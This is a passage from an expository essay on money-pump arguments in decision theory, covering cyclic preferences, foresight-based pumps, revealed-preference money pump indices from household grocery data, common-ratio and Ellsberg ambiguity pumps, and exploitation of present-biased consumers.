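In the first four rows, no more offers follow, so she takes the contract she prefers. Her choices in the other rows depend on those results. If she has accepted the first offer and holds C, accepting B leads to the top row, where she pays $20 to return to A. Refusing leads to the second row, where she ends with B. She prefers A less $20 to B, so she accepts. If she has refused the first offer, accepting the second leads to B and refusing it leads to C, so again she accepts. At the start, accepting leads to A less $20 and refusing leads to B, so she accepts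 all three offers and pays the $20.

She could keep A for free by refusing three times, but she cannot rely on herself to do so, because after two refusals she would take C. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of stages, with a small fee on every trade. The agent expects to accept all later offers whatever it does now, so if it accepts now it will end up one step further round the cycle than if it refuses, and it always prefers the next step.

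### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The table contains predictions about positions a rational agent would never reach. If backward induction is correct, the candidate ought to accept the first offer. Refusing it would be a mistake, and after making it she might reasonably doubt that she would choose well from then on. Yet the table assumes that she would choose well and would expect to.

Gustafsson shows how this kind of doubt could protect her from exploitation. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would perversely refuse the next two and be stuck with C, but that if she refused it, she would choose sensibly and get B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses, gets B and pays nothing. Given these expectations, accepting the first offer would be a mistake, so she expects to choose foolishly only after an earlier foolish choice. It is hard to see why it would be irrational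 to expect that.

Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could explain its earlier departures from it as isolated slips. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that not every agent is that confident in itself, and that two isolated slips in a row would be quite a coincidence. He builds a pump that needs no backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A trader offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she ends up with the same three pints and less money.

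This works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, so the dean could not use it to sell professorships. It also requires that accepting one trade does not affect whether she accepts the others. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it.

### A fee at the first offer

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) solve the problem by putting the offer that carries a fee first. The candidate again holds A. The dean first offers to let her keep it for $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B. If she refuses that, he offers to swap A for C. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer, and if she refuses all three, she keeps A for free.

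At the last offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. So when she is offered B, she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A less $20 and B. She pays the $20 to keep a contract she already owns, because she knows she would otherwise trade it away.

At each of these three choice points, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a problem BI-terminating. The persistent dean's pump is not BI-terminating, since accepting either of his first two offers leads to another offer. In a BI-terminating problem, the agent reaches a later choice point only by departing from backward induction. This allows a proof that avoids the worry about trust, even though it might seem to make that worry worse.

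Suppose it is rational for the candidate to refuse to pay the $20. When the dean then offers B, she has made no mistake and has no new reason to distrust herself. Suppose that refusing B is rational too. She still has no reason to distrust herself, and she can expect to take C at the last offer. But she likes C less than B, so refusing B was not rational after all, and she would take B. Refusing to pay therefore gets her B, when paying would have got her A less $20, which she prefers. So refusing to pay was not rational either, and she must pay.

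The proof assumes only that she stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no mistake. A proof of this kind fails for the persistent dean's pump, because if accepting his first offer were a mistake, we could not predict what she would do afterwards. An agent could still escape the new pump if it had an independent reason to expect to make mistakes, such as a tendency to tire, but that would not be a defence of its preferences.

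The fee can be much larger than $20. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that begins with a demand for $1,000,000.02 to keep A. If the agent refuses, it is offered B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on round the cycle, with each price one cent lower. An agent that reasons by backward induction through the roughly hundred million offers will pay the first demand. This requires it to prefer each option to the next even when the preferred one costs a cent more, however much it has to pay. The candidate's preferences are unlikely to meet this condition, given what the jobs pay.

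The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a defence called self-regulation, in which the agent avoids, where it can, any move that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list of plans. The candidate would never pick A less $20 from a list that includes A, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof applies to her anyway, and he adds a pump that does get her money. The dean will draw lots to decide which of the three contracts she gets, each with equal probability. Before the draw, he offers to let the result stand in return for $20. If she declines, he will offer after the draw to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it, for $40. Assuming her preferences survive a $40 fee, she will accept the swap whichever contract she has drawn. Declining the first offer thus gives her an equal chance of each contract for $40, while accepting it gives her the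 same chances for $20. She would not have picked either outcome from the full list, since refusing both offers costs nothing, so self-regulation gives her no reason to avoid one in favour of the other.

Rabinowicz does not think his own money pump proves cyclic preferences irrational. He argues that an attitude can be well grounded and still leave the person who holds it open to exploitation, and he compares the cyclic agent to someone who has good reason to distrust their later beliefs. He concedes that the comparison can be challenged, because the cyclic agent does not expect to get any worse. That difference seems important because, unlike Maher's driver, the candidate pays to prevent a swap that she would make on exactly the preferences she has now.

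### Cycles in grocery purchases

Economists have looked for cycles in what people buy. Suppose that in one month bread costs $1 and coffee $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two packets of coffee for $5. The next month the prices are reversed, and she buys two loaves and one packet, again for $5. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost $4. Her first purchase suggests she prefers the first basket, since she passed up a cheaper alternative, and her second suggests the opposite. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles of any length.

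Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a cycle is by what a trader could earn from it. Each month the trader sells the shopper the basket she wants for $5 and replenishes his stock with the other basket for $4. After two months he has made $2 and his stock is back where it started. Their money pump index divides this profit by what she spent. If p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p, the index for a cycle of n purchases is

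MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

For the shopper it is 2/10, or 20 percent.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases, because the total number of possible cycles is about 4 × 10²⁵. They found violations in 396 households, and all but one of these showed up in two-purchase cycles. The average index was about 6 percent, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Few households had a typical value above 10 percent. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher values.

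Even these modest figures may overstate the inconsistency, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they tested whether price errors about as large as the coupon discounts could account for the violations, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. But the test is biased towards that result. To make it reject about 5 percent of the observed cycles, they had to assume errors only a fifth as large. Oddly, when they simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom, far fewer than among the real households. They take this to show that random choice is a poor model of irrationality.

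Later work has changed how the trader's profits are added up. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment published under the same title, showed that the mean and median index are impractical to compute for large datasets. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find efficiently. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, consider everything a trader could earn over the whole period. With T purchases, the trader sells the shopper her baskets in the order she wants them and buys the same baskets in whatever order σ is cheapest for him:

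TMP = the largest value, over all orders σ, of the sum of pₜ·(xₜ − x_σ(t)) for t = 1 to T

Finding the best order is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of matching suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the trader matches baskets to prices. Lanier and colleagues prove that this total money pump equals the least the shopper can have overspent, whatever well-behaved utility function she has, provided her overall utility is the sum of her utilities from the separate baskets. The pump is $2 for the bread and coffee shopper.

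The total money pump can also be positive when there is no cycle in revealed preference. Suppose someone buys one bottle of oil at $1 in a lean month and two at $2 each after a pay rise. She never passes up a basket in one month that she reveals a preference for in the other, so she satisfies the axiom. But she spends $5 in total, and a trader could buy the same three bottles for $4 by buying two at $1 and one at $2, so her total money pump is $1. A positive total money pump is therefore weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than a positive money pump index.

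Both measures are static. They calculate what a trader could have earned from a record of purchases, so they can't show whether a household would lose money to an exploiter it knew about. No trader approached these households, and Echenique and colleagues describe theirs as fictional. The job candidate has the same cyclic preferences in every version of her story. With foresight, she loses nothing in the standard pump but loses $20 when the dean asks for his fee first. An index based only on her preferences would be the same in both cases.

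In a purchase record, a cycle is also hard to distinguish from a change of taste. A household that wants more ice cream in summer than in winter could appear to have inconsistent preferences. Echenique and colleagues looked for this seasonal pattern and did not find it. The average index was 1.52 percent between summer and winter and 2.16 percent between winter and spring. However, they note that stores tend to lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change in tastes.

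The trader may need less information than the calculation suggests. Lanier and colleagues show that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs will earn as much per period in the long run as one who foresees every purchase. This assumes that the shopper keeps buying as before after the trader arrives. If she noticed what he was doing, she could buy the same baskets in the order he does and keep the $2 herself.

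## Attitudes to risk and ambiguity that undo a plan

An agent with stable tastes, no cycle in its preferences and a sound rule for learning from evidence can still abandon a plan partway through. Its attitude to risk is enough to cause this if that attitude violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions used to derive expected utility. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. The axiom requires it to prefer a lottery that gives X with probability p, and otherwise Z, to one that gives Y with probability p, and otherwise Z. Z is equally likely in both lotteries, so it should not affect the choice between them.

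### The common-ratio effect

Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this example famous in 1979. Economists call the pattern the common-ratio effect, because both probabilities in the first pair are divided by the same number, here four, to get the second pair. Neither preference looks foolish, since the sure $3,000 removes any risk of leaving with nothing, whereas in the second pair the agent will probably leave with nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize.

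No agent that maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

which is the opposite of the second preference. Some of the people who show the pattern may simply be making mistakes. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* cites an argument by Loomes that random errors are likelier in the second choice, where the two lotteries differ little in expected utility, and that such errors can make the effect look more common than it is.

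The two choices become stages of a single problem if a draw comes first. The draw has a 75 percent chance of failing, in which case the agent gets nothing. If it succeeds, the agent chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Before the draw, planning to take the sure money gives a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The agent plans to gamble. But if the draw succeeds, it faces the original choice and wants the $3,000, even though it made its plan for exactly that case.

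### Paying to switch and paying not to

Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if the draw succeeds. For a $10 fee, the exploiter offers to replace it with a ticket that gives an 80 percent chance of $4,000 if the draw succeeds. The agent accepts, assuming it prefers the new ticket by enough to justify the fee. If the draw succeeds, the exploiter offers to replace the new ticket with $3,000 in cash for another $10 fee, and the agent accepts again.

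| | Draw succeeds | Draw fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first ticket | $3,000 | $0 |
| Making every exchange | $2,980 | −$10 |

The agent ends with the prospect it started with, minus the fees it paid. This money pump works on naive and myopic agents, but a sophisticated agent declines the first offer.

*Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a pump that exploits the sophisticated agent. This time the agent starts with the ticket for the $4,000 gamble. The exploiter announces that if the draw succeeds, he will offer to swap the gamble for $3,000 at no charge. He will not make that offer if the agent pays him $10 now. The agent knows it would accept the swap, which would turn its 20 percent chance of $4,000 into a 25 percent chance of $3,000. It prefers the original chance, so it pays the $10. Whatever the outcome of the draw, it is $10 poorer than if it had refused both offers and kept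 the ticket.

The economist Maurice Allais's best-known example, from 1953, requires a different money pump because it includes no preference about what to choose after a chance event. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's exploiter tosses a coin to decide which pair's less attractive prospect the agent will hold. After the toss, he will offer to swap it for the preferred prospect in that pair for $20, and the agent will accept however the coin lands. Before the toss, he offers to cancel that later offer for $10.

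The agent's chances before the toss are the same whether or not the later exchange takes place: 5 percent for $5 million, 50 percent for $1 million and 45 percent for nothing. It is choosing between these chances less $20 and the same chances less $10, and it pays the $10. Someone who dislikes risk has no more reason than anyone else to prefer the larger fee. So the argument does not require Allais's preferences to be mistaken, but it does require the agent's choice after the toss to depend only on the prospects still open to it.

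### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In 1988, Peter Hammond, whose story of the addictive drug has the same structure as the translator's, based a general argument for expected utility on this assumption. He called his main premise consequentialism. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) summarizes it as the condition that a series of choices in a decision tree is acceptable if and only if the corresponding plan would be acceptable in a single choice among whole plans. Later writers tend to use "consequentialism" more narrowly, as another name for separability.

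The common-ratio case shows how the argument works when its parts are separated:

1. With no draw beforehand, the agent prefers $3,000 to the gamble. By separability, it will also choose the $3,000 after a successful draw.
2. By dynamic consistency, its plan before the draw must then be to take the $3,000.
3. Only the overall probabilities matter to the agent, however many stages produce them. This is called the reduction of compound lotteries. So preferring the plan to take the $3,000 means preferring a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000.

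The same steps work for any prizes and any probability of reaching the choice, so the three principles together imply the independence axiom. An agent that violates the axiom must therefore violate at least one of them. Hammond keeps all three and rejects preferences that violate the axiom. The naive agent violates dynamic consistency, and an agent that cares when it learns the outcome of a chance event may violate reduction.

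Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. He argues that an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to treat a past risk as irrelevant, because having borne the risk may affect what it wants now, even though the bad outcome did not occur. At the choice point, Machina's agent evaluates each option by the overall lottery it completes, as seen from the start of the tree. The gamble completes a 20 percent chance of $4,000, and the sure money completes a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The agent gambles, as it planned to. It refuses to pay to exchange its ticket back, and it also refuses to pay to keep the exploiter away, because it knows it would turn down his $3,000.

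The example of a parent with one concert ticket and two children makes the idea more plausible. She would rather toss a coin for the ticket than give it to either child outright, which breaks independence because she prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes. If the elder child won and the parent ignored the past, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Most people would say that the younger child has had a fair chance and that the matter is settled.

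Hammond's defenders can answer that "the elder child gets the ticket after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the elder child gets the ticket", so the parent's preferences don't violate independence. Such a difference is harder to find in the common-ratio case, because after a successful draw the agent has the same options as someone who never faced a draw, and nobody else has any claim on the money. Machina's rule also needs a starting point for the tree. The agent has survived other risks in its life, and if they all count, it must keep a record of them to know whether to take $3,000. If only some count, the rule's defenders must explain why this draw is one of them. McClennen's resolute agent also gives up separability, but unlike Machina's agent, it acts against a present preference.

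### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

An agent may also dislike bets whose probabilities it doesn't know, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in 1961 with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on either black or yellow than on either red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

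One standard model, maxmin expected utility, gives the agent a set of probability distributions, or priors, here one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. The agent values a bet at its lowest expected payoff under any of these priors. Suppose someone will draw a ball and announce only whether it is yellow, and the agent updates each prior separately by conditionalization.

| Bet that pays $100 on | Lowest expected payoff at first | After hearing "not yellow" |
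|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $0 |

At first, "black or yellow" is worth $67 because any shortage of black balls is made up by extra yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet can pay only on black, and for all the agent knows there are no black balls. So the agent starts out preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" and reverses that preference when it learns this. A naive agent that holds "red or yellow" will pay $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow", and another $1 to switch back if it learns the ball is not yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent has paid $1 to exchange one winning bet for another.

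In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition called rectangularity that prevents such reversals. If the agent's set of priors is rectangular, any probability of "not yellow" from one prior can be combined with any probability of red given "not yellow" from another, and the resulting prior is also in the set. The worst case for a whole plan then combines the worst case for the announcement with the worst case after each possible announcement. The agent can therefore work backwards through the tree without changing its ranking of plans.

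The urn's original set of priors is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" both range from 1/3 to 1, but in the original priors one is high when the other is low. Combining them freely gives red a probability anywhere from 1/9 to 1. "Black or yellow" then has a lowest expected payoff of $0, because red might be certain, while the lowest for "red or yellow" is still $33. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, so there is no reversal. But the agent no longer has Ellsberg's preferences, and is no longer sure that a third of the balls are red.

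Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defends ambiguity-averse agents by asking what they expect to learn. In his example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-in-three chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad performance. A theorist might assume that the company will announce only whether performance was bad, while the investor may think it could also announce nothing. Her plan then covers two cases in which she must still choose, and if she wants a different investment in each, her present preference cannot match both. Changing her mind after one particular announcement therefore does not prove her inconsistent. Hill also proves that if she expects exactly the announcements the theorist assumes, consistency requires her beliefs to be essentially rectangular, and she will not have Ellsberg's preferences to begin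 with.

This is a good answer to a theorist who has only guessed what the investor expects, but it seems less helpful against an exploiter who says in advance exactly what he will reveal. To stay consistent, the agent would have to doubt the number of red balls just because it will hear something about the yellow ones.

### A pump with fewer assumptions

Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion each relied on assumptions that a defender could reject. According to Elga and Gustafsson, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's 2009 example assumes an agent that chooses naively. Seidenfeld's 1988 result relies on a strong form of backward induction and on lotteries with known probabilities. Epstein and Le Breton's 1993 result relies on a modified version of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, including one under which an agent's beliefs may not depend on the stakes. Elga and Gustafsson's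 2026 pump requires none of these assumptions. It also works whether the agent reasons with sets of priors, ranges of probability or a method not yet devised.

The agent will see the results of a fair coin toss and a draw from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. It prefers a $100 bet on heads to one on red, and a $100 bet on tails to one on black. Before it sees either result, someone will tell it whether the results "match" (heads and red, or tails and black).

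If the announcement is "match", a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on black does, so the agent has no reason to prefer either bet in each pair. If it is "no match", red wins exactly when tails does, and black wins exactly when heads does. If the agent would then like tails at least as much as heads, it would also like red at least as much as heads, so its present preference for heads over red will not survive either announcement. If it would instead like heads better than tails, it would also like black better than tails, so its present preference for tails over black will not survive either announcement. In both cases, the agent knows in advance that it will lose at least one of the two preferences, whichever announcement it hears. The announcement connects the coin to the urn, so once the agent has heard it, a bet on the coin is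 no less ambiguous than a bet on the urn.

In the case where the announcement removes the preference for heads over red, the agent starts with a bet on heads that carries a $1 charge. After the announcement, the exploiter will offer to exchange this bet for a bet on red with no charge. The agent knows that, whatever the announcement is, it will accept, because red will then be at least as good as heads and the exchange saves $1. But before the announcement it prefers heads with a $2 charge to red, so it accepts the exploiter's offer to cancel the announcement and the exchange for another $1. It could have kept its bet with only the original $1 charge by refusing every offer. Elga and Gustafsson give a variant for naive and myopic agents. The argument also works against ambiguity-seeking agents if the coin and the urn are swapped.

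The argument still requires that the agent can compare any two bets, both before and after the announcement, and that its preferences are transitive. The agent must foresee its later choices, but only at points it could reach without having made a mistake. It must also satisfy what Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, which means that once it has ruled something out, what a bet would have paid in that case no longer matters. In their example of a lottery with 500 numbers, someone who learns that the winning number is 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by looking at what they pay on those two numbers.

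Learning Elimination is hard to fault when only the tickets matter, but it conflicts with Machina's view. His agent, on hearing "no match", would still take account of what its bets would have paid on a match. A defender of ambiguity aversion can therefore resist this pump in the same way as the common-ratio pump, though the reply has the same drawback. Elga and Gustafsson also accept that inferring irrationality from exploitability needs further support, including a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity are safe from such pumps.

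### What people plan and what they do

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used common-ratio problems with real money to test which of Hammond's principles people violate. They tested four: separability, the reduction of compound lotteries, frame independence (describing the same options differently should not change the choice) and timing independence (an agent should choose the same option whether it decides before or after the chance event). They found violations only of timing independence, which suggests that people change their plans.

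Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested separability again, under conditions meant to produce violations. Each participant faced one problem for real money, a choice between £8 for sure and an 80 percent chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with nothing. A third group had to pick six of the eight squares in turn, only one of which was losing. Participants in either the second or third group had a 25 percent chance of reaching the choice.

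On Machina's account, people with common-ratio preferences should gamble more after surviving a risk. Some psychological research suggests the opposite, because people in a good mood tend to avoid serious risks, and six lucky picks should improve their mood more than one. The experiment found no evidence that the earlier risks affected the choice. The two effects might have cancelled out, but they would have had to do so in both groups. This is some evidence against Machina's theory as a description of people, but it does not refute his claim that such an agent would be rational.

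*When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same subjects several versions of the common-ratio problem and found that the level of the probabilities was an important factor in violations of reduction. Most subjects in the experiment that Hey reports were resolute, and resolute people do not treat the past as irrelevant.

People make larger changes to their plans when they watch their gains and losses build up. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compares the plans of traders and laboratory participants with their later choices. An earlier working paper with the same title (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) describes 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015, who mostly bet on exchange rates. Whenever they opened a position, the brokerage made them set a loss and a gain at which the position would close automatically. They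 could change these limits later or close the position themselves.

Forty-six percent of traders most often planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they were aiming for, 32 percent most often planned the reverse, and 22 percent most often left the two limits equal, which was the default. But traders who were losing tended to move the loss limit further away, and traders who were winning tended to sell before they reached the gain limit. Taking borrowed money into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger.

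Some traders may have had good reasons to revise their limits, because price changes can reflect new information. The main laboratory experiment ruled this out by using 50-cent bets that were equally likely to double or be lost. Of its 295 participants, 97 could take one bet, 99 could take up to 26 in a row and stop at any time, and 99 first had to set binding limits on their gains and losses over the same 26 rounds. Of those in the last group who then chose to bet, 84 percent set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. On average they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. Participants without binding limits were instead over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

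Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities, avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. With two $1 bets, an agent that plans to stop after a loss and continue after a win has a one-in-four chance of winning $2, a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a one-in-two chance of losing $1. The small chance of $2 makes this plan attractive. After a first win, the chance of reaching $2 has risen to one in two, so it no longer gets the extra weight, and keeping the $1 looks better. As in the common-ratio case, the agent judges the gamble differently after surviving the first risk. After a first loss, the agent is behind and seeks risk, so it continues for the chance to break even.

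Either the plan or the departure from it could be the mistake, because the same distorted weights can shape both. To investigate, the researchers asked another 160 people, after one bet, for the most they were willing to win or lose in total. When they thought about final totals, people returned to the cautious pattern, with limits on gains nearly three times their limits on losses. This supports treating the original plan as what people want, though a different question might have favoured the later choices.

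Nobody pumped money out of the participants, because the bets were fair and changing plans did not alter the average result. The traders were worse off, because active retail traders in this market lose money on average and a plan they would not keep could have drawn them in. In the laboratory, people were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting when their limits were binding, so some of them seem to have foreseen that they might not keep to their plans. But in a further experiment with 149 people, about as many started betting with limits they could override as with binding ones, and 80.7 percent of those who reached an overridable limit went on betting.

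## Preferences that shift as time passes

The people in the betting experiments changed their plans after winning or losing, but plans can also fail just because time passes. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, 30 days later, prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. She faces no risk and has learned nothing new. Whether her preference reverses depends on how she discounts, or how much less weight she gives a benefit the longer she must wait for it.

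### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting multiplies the weight by the same factor, δ. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, write the value of consuming x₁, x₂ and x₃ on three successive days as

u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)

where u is the value of a day's consumption on the day itself. On day 2, the agent values what remains at u(x₂) + δu(x₃). This is the rest of the day-1 formula divided by δ, and dividing every total by the same number does not change which total is highest. The agent therefore still wants to do what it planned.

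Hyperbolic discounting weights a benefit t days away by 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. If k is 0.2, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = $91.67 today, so the agent would rather have $100 now. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7 = $14.29 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.28, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. It switches to the $100 once that payment is less than five days away.

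Surveys suggest that people discount short delays more steeply than long ones. According to *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, people typically ask for $100 in ten years to give up $15 today, which implies an annual discount rate of about 19 percent. Their answers for a much shorter delay imply a rate of about 345 percent. The slides add that choices about money are a poor measure of impatience. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever sum is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient she is. Doubt that the later payment will arrive is also a reason to take the earlier one, separate from impatience.

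Economists mostly use a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968:

u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)]

The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything later than today by the same proportion. The resulting extra weight on today is called present bias. On day 1, the agent gives day 3 a weight of δ relative to day 2. Once day 2 is today, that relative weight drops to βδ.

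Luttmer and Mariotti (2005), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, give a condition that covers all these cases. Let δ₁ be the weight of a benefit one day away and δ₂ the weight of a benefit two days away. The weight of a benefit on day 3 relative to one on day 2 is δ₂/δ₁ when judged on day 1 and δ₁ when judged on day 2. It stays the same only if δ₂ = δ₁².

### Two trades that leave less on every day

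*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) shows how a trader can exploit present bias. A consumer has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 units on day 2 and 1 unit on day 3, written (3, 2, 1). She gives every later day half the weight of the current day, so β is ½ and δ is 1. Her utility from each day's consumption is its natural logarithm, so an extra unit matters less to her the more she already has that day. She is naive, so on day 1 she believes she will weigh days 2 and 3 equally when day 2 comes.

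On day 1 a trader with no competitors offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for everything she has. She accepts and consumes 2.91. On day 2 he offers to replace the remaining (1.46, 1.46) with (1.84, 0.92), and she accepts again.

| Holding | Valued on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | Day 1 | ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) = 1.4452 |
| (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | Day 1 | ln 2.91 + ½(ln 1.46 + ln 1.46) = 1.4466 |
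| (1.46, 1.46) | Day 2 | ln 1.46 + ½ ln 1.46 = 0.5677 |
| (1.84, 0.92) | Day 2 | ln 1.84 + ½ ln 0.92 = 0.5681 |

Each trade leaves her slightly better off by her preferences at the time. Without rounding, Laibson's offers leave her exactly indifferent, so the trader would have to add a little. But she ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less for every day than she started with.

On day 1, she weights days 2 and 3 equally, so she gives up some consumption to make her consumption on those two days equal. On day 2, she gives up some more to make it unequal again. The trader gains 0.17 units from the first exchange and 0.16 from the second, assuming he can move goods between days at no cost. The translator also paid her broker twice, once to swap and once to swap back.

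The trader knows something about the consumer's future that she does not, but he doesn't need this knowledge to exploit her, so he doesn't break the rule that an exploiter may not rely on better information. Laibson models the offers as coming from a series of monopolists, one each day. Each needs to know only what the consumer wants on the day he meets her, and he profits from his own trade whether or not the others ever turn up.

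### Why the sophisticated consumer keeps what she has

A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences knows that if she accepts (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), she will end up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). On day 1 she values that outcome at only 1.3313, so she refuses.

The trader might try a different first offer. Whatever he leaves her for the last two days, she expects to trade it on day 2 for a pattern with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3. He can therefore do no better than to offer such a pattern at the start: a units on day 1, 2c on day 2 and c on day 3. Her day-1 value for it is

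ln a + ½(ln 2c + ln c) = ln a + ln c + ½ ln 2

Her original holding is worth ln 3 + ½ ln 2, so she accepts only if a × c is at least 3. The offer costs the trader a + 3c units. The product of a and 3c must be at least 9, and two positive numbers whose product is at least 9 have a sum of at least 6. The sum is exactly 6 only when both numbers are 3, so the cheapest offer she would accept is (3, 2, 1), which she already has.

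If she refuses, she can also count on keeping (2, 1). That is the pattern she will want on day 2, so a second trader could not profit either. On day 1 she would have liked a more even split, but she cannot get one that will last.

### Competition between traders

A naive consumer loses nothing if enough traders compete for her business. Suppose competition forces them to exchange a unit on any day for a unit on any other. On day 1, the naive consumer trades (3, 2, 1) for (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2, she trades the remaining (1.5, 1.5) for (2, 1). She changes her mind just as before, but she finishes with (3, 2, 1) because no trader takes a margin.

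Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general theorem of this kind. In a competitive equilibrium, where everyone takes prices as given and supply equals demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, list the main assumptions. Consumers know current and future prices, which do not change from one day to the next. Their preferences are time-separable, meaning that overall utility is the sum of a separate term for each day's consumption, and each term rises with consumption but by less and less.

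The fixed prices provide much of the protection. Each trade exchanges goods of equal market value, so a consumer who spends everything she has must end with goods worth as much as those she began with, and cannot end up with less on every day. She could suffer a sure loss only by leaving some wealth unspent, and with time-separable preferences she has no reason to do that. Any extra wealth she carries into day 2 will raise her consumption on both remaining days, which she welcomes on day 1 even if she dislikes how she will divide it.

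The theorem implies that if traders compete, we should not expect to see people trading themselves into poverty, even when everyone is present-biased. This weakens a common money-pump argument in economics, of which Laibson describes two versions. In one, consumers with inconsistent preferences lose their wealth and so stop mattering to the economy. In the other, such preferences must be rare because we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty.

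Market purchases may not reveal the inconsistency in any other way. Selden and Wei show that with logarithmic utility and fixed prices, naive and sophisticated consumers consume the same amounts, and a single unchanging utility function accounts for both. With Laibson's numbers, their formula gives

ln x₁ + ⅔ ln x₂ + ⅓ ln x₃

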